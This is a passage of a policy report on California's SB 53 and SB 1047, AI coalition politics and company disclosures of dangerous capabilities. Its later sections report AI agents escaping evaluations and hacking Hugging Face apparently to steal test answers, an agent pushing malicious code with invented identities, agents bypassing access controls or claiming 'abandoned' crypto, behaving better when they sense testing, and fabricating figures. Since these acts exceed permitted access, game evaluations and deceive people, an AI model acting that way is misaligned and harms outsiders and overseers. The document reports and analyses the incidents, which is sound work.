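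When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. About every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office.

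Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades its developer's or user's control; or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition narrows the law, so an attack might not count if a hacker closely supervised the model while it shut down a power grid.

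The table compares the law with the final text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
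| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

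SB 53 was stricter before its last amendments. It had required outside audits from 2030, set a maximum fine of $10 million, and covered developers with revenue above $100 million. The new maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened it.

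The late amendments also reduced protection for whistleblowers, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. They removed contractors and limited coverage to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law, as Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out.

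### The objections that remained

In a letter that the committee's staff quoted at length, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They complained, without calling the harms hypothetical, that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models" because it exempted smaller companies. They cited the working group, which had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size.

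In 2024 the same chamber had objected that SB 1047 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. For SB 53, it wanted a law that focused on "model risk, not developer size". This new argument may have been partly tactical, since a bill that covered small companies would have drawn more opposition, but it makes sense only if some models are dangerous.

The other objections in the letter were about how the law would operate. The three groups thought a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential risk summaries. They also wanted the bill to say that developers were not responsible for models that other people had substantially modified.

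Chamber of Progress, which had called SB 1047's scenarios "speculative fiction", also opposed SB 53, but the staff analysis did not quote its reasons. The staff themselves contrasted established harms such as deepfakes with "more speculative risks", meaning loss of control and widespread harm caused by malicious users. They presented this as a dilemma rather than a reason to do nothing, since early rules might prove unnecessary and late ones might come after the damage.

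More than 50 organisations supported the bill, including labour unions, children's groups and AI safety organisations. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. It told the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work.

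### New evidence or lighter duties?

The legislature passed both bills, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. He had already written in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe, which suggests that he did not need new evidence to accept that the danger deserved a law. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, whatever their use, but the same is true of SB 53. The bills differ much more in the duties they impose. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

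The timing also suggests that SB 53 succeeded more because of its lighter duties than because of new evidence. The working group recommended disclosure and whistleblower protection in March, when it still considered the evidence inconclusive. Legislators weakened the bill in September, after the group had reported that the evidence was stronger. If new evidence had been the main reason for the bill's success, the duties would probably have become stricter.

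Much of the evidence on weapons that the committee's staff cited was also available when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Their chemical example was the 2022 experiment with a drug-design system, and their biological example was a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots helped students identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The staff's newer evidence was mostly about models that deceived people or evaded human control in tests.

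New evidence still made a difference. Newsom had asked for an empirical basis for regulation, and his own experts gave him one. Wiener's office quoted their finding on weapons and loss of control when urging Newsom to sign. Opponents would also have found it harder in 2025 to say, as Chamber of Progress had said of SB 1047, that the dangers had "no basis in reality".

The two explanations overlap, because a light duty needs less evidence to justify it. If the danger turns out to be small, California will have required some rich companies to publish documents that many of them were already writing. A ban on releasing a model could cost a company far more. Zoe Lofgren objected in 2024 that the evidence was too thin for such a restrictive law, but that objection is much weaker against a law designed to collect evidence.

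Changes in federal policy may also have helped SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he cited work by the federal AI Safety Institute as a source of future guidance. By 2025 the federal government had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Anthropic told the committee that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

### The first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and faced its first serious test that July, when two OpenAI models escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

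Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk can also qualify, as can a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion will usually not qualify. This is partly because the September amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. SB 1047 would also have required developers to report dangerous incidents that hurt nobody. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener now says that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

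The law lets companies keep most near misses private, which matters for the argument over speculation because near misses are some of the best evidence about disasters that have not happened. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition, so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials, and then widening it as officials learned more. OpenAI did disclose the hack publicly and told the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

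In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would address the Hugging Face incident fairly precisely, but would do less about a model that escaped and caused other kinds of harm.

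Because SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, outsiders can check whether they comply. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog that had supported the bill, said OpenAI might have broken the law (*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini, 2026). It said OpenAI had released new models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one for loss of control. Before SB 53, a company that broke such a promise would mainly have risked embarrassment. The accusation does not show that the models were dangerous.

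California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. He called OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a legal doctrine centuries older than AI, and Bommasani and colleagues had predicted this kind of case, writing that without clear rules for a new technology, oversight often falls to courts applying old ones.

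The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents in January 2027. AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems in the year the first summary covers, but those break-ins did not meet the law's threshold, so the summary will be empty unless another incident did. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by January 2027 whether to change which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can make the change.

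## Alliances between present-harm and catastrophic-risk advocates

A coalition as broad as the one behind SB 53 would have been hard to build in early 2023, because some of the best-known researchers on present harms were telling the public that talk of catastrophe was part of the problem.

### The pause letter and its critics

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 2,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic parrots" is a nickname for language models that string words together without understanding them.

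The paper's four listed authors objected within days. In a statement of 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They called the letter's risks hypothetical and "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism" (quoted in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*), the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority. Meanwhile, they said, companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining a great deal of power.

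Besides objecting to the lost attention, Gebru and colleagues argued that calling a model a powerful digital mind leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust it too readily, and blame the software for what its makers did. They wanted laws requiring developers to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering models' output. They argued that companies had chosen to race towards ever larger models for profit, and that the race was not inevitable.

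They also said that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, which is a little harsh. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted, the signatories asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and automate away all the jobs. But these questions were about where the technology was heading, and they offered nothing to the people whose labour or art had gone into existing models. Both sides agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

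Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a problem that the EU and California later tried to solve with computing thresholds. She added that the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

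In 2023, critics of the AI industry were already calling catastrophic risks "hypothetical", the word the industry's lobbyists would use against SB 1047 a year later. But the critics wanted more regulation of developers, and within weeks Timnit Gebru was helping to lead the AI Now brief that called on the EU to cover general-purpose models in its AI Act.

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, used that same brief to argue that one law could address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Its one-page document, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, endorses two of the brief's demands: legal liability for developers and scrutiny of models during development. It also endorses human oversight of high-risk systems, a proposal from the EU's draft AI Act. Liability would help people harmed by bias or misinformation and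 give companies a reason to think about safety before release. Rules on training data could reduce bias and protect copyright, and might also make a model less likely to learn the wrong goal. A person with the power to override a system can correct an unfair decision or switch off a dangerous machine.

The two causes overlap on general rules such as liability, but they diverge when someone has to decide what developers must test for, as the drafters of the EU's code of practice found. The center also hoped that oversight of training data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research", which only people who already think the pace is dangerous would consider a benefit.

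Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration in February 2023, took the same position. According to VentureBeat, she cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which said that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention.

Emily Bender, a linguist and another of the four, was not persuaded. In May 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell had gone to work. That makes it harder to call the claims of power unsubstantiated, but it does not help the people on her list. Someone could accept everything the companies say about their models and still think that legislators were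 neglecting wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, two of the harms described in Scientific American.

### Who joined the campaign for SB 1047

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told the Assembly that without the bill, citizens' safety "could be imperiled" and national security could be seriously harmed. The other two were Encode Justice, which represented young people, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power.

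The June 2024 version of the bill included provisions that could appeal to people more concerned about corporate power than about catastrophic risks. It would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener said would let startups, researchers and community groups help develop large models. Developers who sold access to a covered model would have had to publish their prices, and would have been barred from discriminating unlawfully or shutting out competitors when granting access.

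Even so, few groups outside the AI field had joined by June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters, including the sponsors, and most were AI safety groups, startups or investors. The main exceptions were the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation, and the Californian arm of Indivisible, a progressive campaign network.

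Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, said they would support the bill only if legislators amended it. The committee's staff did not quote their reasons, but one provision seems an obvious problem for a privacy group. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to record each customer's identity, source of payment and internet addresses, and keep the records for seven years. Safety campaigners would want those records to trace whoever trained a dangerous model, but keeping them would also create a new store of personal data.

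The committee's list of opponents includes no civil-rights groups. The Civil Justice Association of California is on the list, but it represents businesses that want fewer lawsuits. The opponents who put present harms first were mostly politicians. Lofgren had made that argument in her letter to Wiener. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and San Francisco Mayor London Breed opposed the bill.

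The staff tried to connect the two causes. Before discussing extinction, they quoted the principles of TechEquity, a group concerned with AI in jobs, housing and healthcare, including that "the burden of proof must lie with developers". Gebru and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2023. However, TechEquity was not among the registered supporters of SB 1047, and the shared principle doesn't specify what developers must prove. The bill required them to address the risk of mass casualties, but not the risk of unfair rejections, such as for jobs or housing.

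More groups joined once SB 1047 reached Newsom. In *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024), The Verge published letters urging him to sign from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her. Film and television performers, many of them SAG-AFTRA members, also wrote. By then Newsom had signed two bills restricting digital replicas, AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance. The performers thanked him for those bills but said that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone", according to The Verge.

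It probably helped that the performers already had their own law on cloned voices, so they could ask for a bill on catastrophic risk without giving up any of those protections. Their letter mattered politically because opponents could no longer say that only AI researchers with unusual beliefs wanted the bill. It was not expert evidence about the danger, since actors know no more about bioweapons than other people do.

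Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide, noting that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were based in California.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had spent the previous year on catastrophic risk, joined three groups for children and young people to oppose it: Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. On 21 May Common Sense Media (2025) announced a letter from 77 organisations, and by 28 June Encode AI (2025) counted more than 140. The coalition said the ban would give AI companies "no rules, no accountability,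 and total control".

The members had different laws in mind. The children's groups, joined by the teachers' union AFT, wanted to keep state rules on what technology companies may do with young users. Consumer and civil-rights groups worried about people left without recourse. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited a patient whom an AI system denies life-saving care, someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image, and an older person cheated by scammers (Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*). It also objected that Congress was using broadband money as a bargaining chip.

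Children's and AI safety groups also took up the artists' case. More than 130 organisations warned in a letter that the ban would freeze state protections for artists and creators, according to MacKenzie in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*. Musicians had an ally in Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had asked Altman two years earlier about payment for Garth Brooks.

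Most of the laws that the AI safety groups stood to lose had not yet been passed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, listed transparency requirements first among the things the ban could undo, ahead of rules for young people and protections for artists. SB 53, which consists largely of such requirements, was then before the California legislature. Under a ten-year ban, California could have passed the bill but not enforced it until the mid-2030s, long after the dates that Amodei and Bengio had given the Senate.

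Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban by making a deal with Blackburn, who had argued that the first Senate text undermined state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. The new version shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy. The groups did not think the exemption was solid. A solid one might have split the coalition, because children's groups would have had less reason to keep fighting for disclosure rules on frontier models. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the deal did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" and called it "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP.

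The deal collapsed, and Blackburn proposed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the ban altogether. On 1 July the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 (Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025)).

The margin makes the question look more settled than it was. Common Sense Media said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as though it might survive, and once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, senators who liked the idea had little reason to keep supporting it. The advocacy groups also can't take all the credit. Inside Privacy counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, and they had their own powers to defend. CNN (2025) reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican in the House, had threatened to vote against the whole budget bill over the ban.

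Polling also seemed to favour the coalition. In a survey by Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights, more than four in five voters agreed that AI was exciting but risky, and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The question was leading, and it came from an organisation campaigning for one of the answers. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* reports a more useful finding, that nearly three quarters wanted both states and the federal government to set rules.

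A coalition needs much less agreement to block a ban than to write a law. Each member needs to value only one of the laws at risk, such as one on chatbots for teenagers or one on safety plans for frontier models, and members do not have to agree on which harm is worse. This helps explain why the 2025 campaign attracted several times as many organisations as SB 1047 had in June 2024. For the same reason, the campaign is weak evidence of whether these groups could agree on a federal law to replace the states' laws.

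### Sanders, Bannon and Trahan in September 2026

The Future of Life Institute, whose letter had started the quarrel of 2023, organised the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people attended. The institute was promoting a declaration that called for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. Gebru and colleagues had criticised the institute for leaving out concentrated power, so its stated position, at least, had moved some way towards theirs.

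Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, spoke about both kinds of harm. He said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*). He and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced a bill with the same two aims. Sanders also told AI executives to stop funding political committees that target candidates who favour strong rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

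Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, spoke after Sanders. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon shared Sanders's anger at the industry and said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". But he wanted the opposite policy on China, cutting it off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. He also thought that Congress was too slow to pass a law and that the president would therefore have to act alone.

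The two positions on China are hard to combine. A treaty to pause AI needs China's cooperation and a way for each side to check the other's compliance, and the United States would struggle to get either while trying to quarantine China's AI industry. A president might threaten the quarantine to get the treaty, but neither man proposed that. For the moment, they agreed that the companies had too much power and that the government was doing too little.

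Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a narrower proposal, a bill she had written with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had joked about robots with red laser eyes. Under the bill, large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), she told the assembly that the bill would make AI safety the Commerce Department's job, so that the work would happen in public view and not inside the national security agencies.

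Disclosure is the easiest remedy for such a mixed group to share. Sanders could use a company's published risk assessment to argue for a pause, and a union or a civil-rights lawyer could use it to argue for something else. Liability suits nearly as many aims, but it can divide people who agree about the harm. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a joint ballot measure in California on children's safety. Several advocacy groups protested that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks, and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold after meeting with them (*Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*). The dispute was not about catastrophic risk, since everyone involved except perhaps OpenAI was campaigning against present harms.

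### The price of a federal law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, strains these alliances more than disagreement over which harms matter most does. Trahan's bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some AI safety advocates and some Democrats.

The 2025 ban threatened three kinds of state law: those that make frontier developers publish safety plans, as SB 53 does; those that make developers disclose what data they trained on, as Gebru and colleagues wanted; and those that let a singer sue someone who clones her voice. Supporters of all three had a reason to fight it. A law that preempted only state rules on development would probably leave the voice-cloning laws in place. Supporters of SB 53 would lose a state law but get a federal one on the same subject, which could be a good trade if the federal duties were at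 least as strict and covered all fifty states. Supporters of training-data disclosure would also lose their state laws, but the federal framework they got in return would address a different risk from the ones that concern them.

Cantwell's position allows for a compromise. She opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and in September she asked for strong federal rules and independent testing. Common Sense Media is further from a compromise. After the 2025 vote, it said states must keep their "fundamental right to lead" on AI. For a group that works mainly through state legislatures, even a good federal law is a setback if it stops states from responding to the next product.

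Supporters of Trahan's bill could reply that a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass any safety law without some preemption, and that three years is much shorter than ten. Three years is still a long time in AI. Trahan told the assembly that her bill should "just be the start", but no state could go further in regulating how companies develop their models until the three years were up.

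## Companies' reports of dangerous capabilities as evidence

Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are based on the assumption that legislators can learn from what developers report about their own models. From May 2025, legislators had a growing number of these reports, at first about what models might help people do and later about what models had done without being asked. Developers know their models best, but they also sell them, and outsiders can rarely repeat their tests.

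### Two precautionary ratings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards as meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. The company's policy requires them when a model reaches a set level of ability with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

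Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 included a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Those who had the model wrote better plans. The gap did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it was large enough that Anthropic could not rule this out.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks for a user. It treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution and had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could provide such help. The product had scored about the same on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High.

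Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. But OpenAI had assigned the rating as a precaution, because it could not rule out this danger. Anyone who repeats Fortune's description in a hearing wrongly presents the danger as one that OpenAI had found.

The ratings partly rebut the claim that there is no evidence for the biological danger. They are weak evidence about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent themselves, but better evidence about the trend, because Anthropic had been able to conclude that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards. Amodei had told the Senate in July 2023 that models might supply all the missing steps to a biological weapon within two to three years. If he was right, one would expect a company to stop being confident at about this time that its models were harmless, but a cautious company might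 do the same even if he was wrong.

Anthropic compared its model with existing tools. It designed its safeguards to block help beyond what was already possible without language models, and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. The safeguards also burden the company, because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. A sceptical legislator could conclude from the same fact that OpenAI's rating measures the company's caution rather than the product's danger.

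### Spies who used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, reported that hackers had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The model did 80–90% of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data for removal.

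After this report, nobody could say that large-scale hacking by AI had never happened. But spying on 30 organisations was not the kind of catastrophe that SB 1047 or SB 53 covered, since it fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The 80–90% figure measures how much labour the hackers saved, not how much additional harm AI enabled them to do. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, provided their time is the only limit. That would be a large increase in risk, but a state-sponsored group probably has plenty of staff, so the saving might matter more to a small criminal gang. Outsiders cannot calculate the share without the records of what the hackers typed, which Anthropic holds.

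Yann LeCun alleged that the report served regulatory capture. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, had made the same accusation against Anthropic more generally, saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

The claim that people who warn have an interest in being believed applies to Anthropic, which had just supported SB 53. But Anthropic also had an interest in keeping quiet, because it was telling customers in the report that foreign spies had used its product. Its motives don't determine whether hackers attacked 30 organisations. Those organisations could confirm or deny the attacks, so the report is easier to check than a rating based on a company's private tests.

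The campaign later became part of the case for federal law. In a letter to Congress of 29 July 2026, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, cited hackers' use of Claude to argue that a new incident at OpenAI was not "an isolated anomaly". However, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out, people directed Claude throughout the spying campaign, even though it carried out most of the operations by itself. Nobody had told the agents at OpenAI to attack anyone.

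### July 2026: agents attack outsiders

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of agents (copies of the models working on their own) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The evidence that the attack took place does not depend on OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

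The same OpenAI model also broke into the systems of Modal Labs, a New York technology company, as its chief technology officer told Reuters.

The Hugging Face attack was a real case of loss of control, and it showed legislators how such a loss can happen. The agents were pursuing a goal and broke the rules when they found that this helped them reach it. But some specialists blamed the company more than the model. Jake Williams, a security researcher, told Fortune that he strongly suspected "a control failure" in OpenAI's testing laboratory, and called Altman's description of the system as "highly isolated" either a cop-out or a marketing strategy. Legislators did not have to choose between these explanations, since a model that tries to break out is more dangerous if the company running it can't contain it.

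Members of Congress reacted within days. Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. According to Rep. Lieu's office, six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell used the attack to argue for federal testing and added that AI "can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons". The attack was a break-in at a software company, so it is not evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true.

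Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, argued for fewer safeguards on models while legislators were asking for more. The leading American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish defence from offence, so the company used a Chinese open model instead. He argued that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

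### The British test

On 28 July, monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, flagged data leaving a test system through a network that people use to hide the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent had gone beyond its task, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

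AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved such actions. That is about 21%, compared with one of the 79 runs with other models, or about 1%.

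Most of the evidence in this dispute cannot counter the objection that nobody can estimate the probability. These figures counter it slightly, because they are frequencies observed under known conditions. But AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous behaviour, a combination that it says does not reflect how the public uses them. Nobody can use a 21% rate in a hacking exercise to estimate how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in an ordinary task such as editing a spreadsheet, let alone how likely a catastrophe is.

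AISI then replayed the most serious scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

It is hard to accuse AISI of self-interest. It has no model to sell, and the incident embarrassed it because the agents had attacked strangers from its own computers.

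### What the companies found in their records

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

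The rate of four cases in 481 million transcripts is only weak reassurance, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so gave Claude no obvious opportunity to attack anyone. The four cases also have an innocent explanation that doesn't apply to the British test. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The cases are better evidence that companies lose track of their tests than that Claude knowingly attacks real people.

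OpenAI began disclosing incidents in September under a voluntary framework, after safety researchers and journalists had revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki page and used it as a message board. It had disclosed 19 by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered many of them months later. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet, considered whether it was allowed to use the money, and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

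Other cases are much less alarming. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that invented earnings figures for a county in California and another that made up a source. Chatbots were inventing facts long before 2026. METR has counted 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and its definition of an incident also covers faked results. A legislator who quotes the total without saying what it includes could make the problem sound more or less serious than it is.

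In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of the break-in until September. The incident led the government to plan new laws, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of Parliament.

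On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. A government review had also suggested a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor" but said that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". The case for rapid notification does not depend on that forecast, because a three-month delay was already a problem.

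### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley, who had questioned Altman and Amodei in 2023, chaired a hearing on 30 September 2026 called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He had invited Altman, who did not attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

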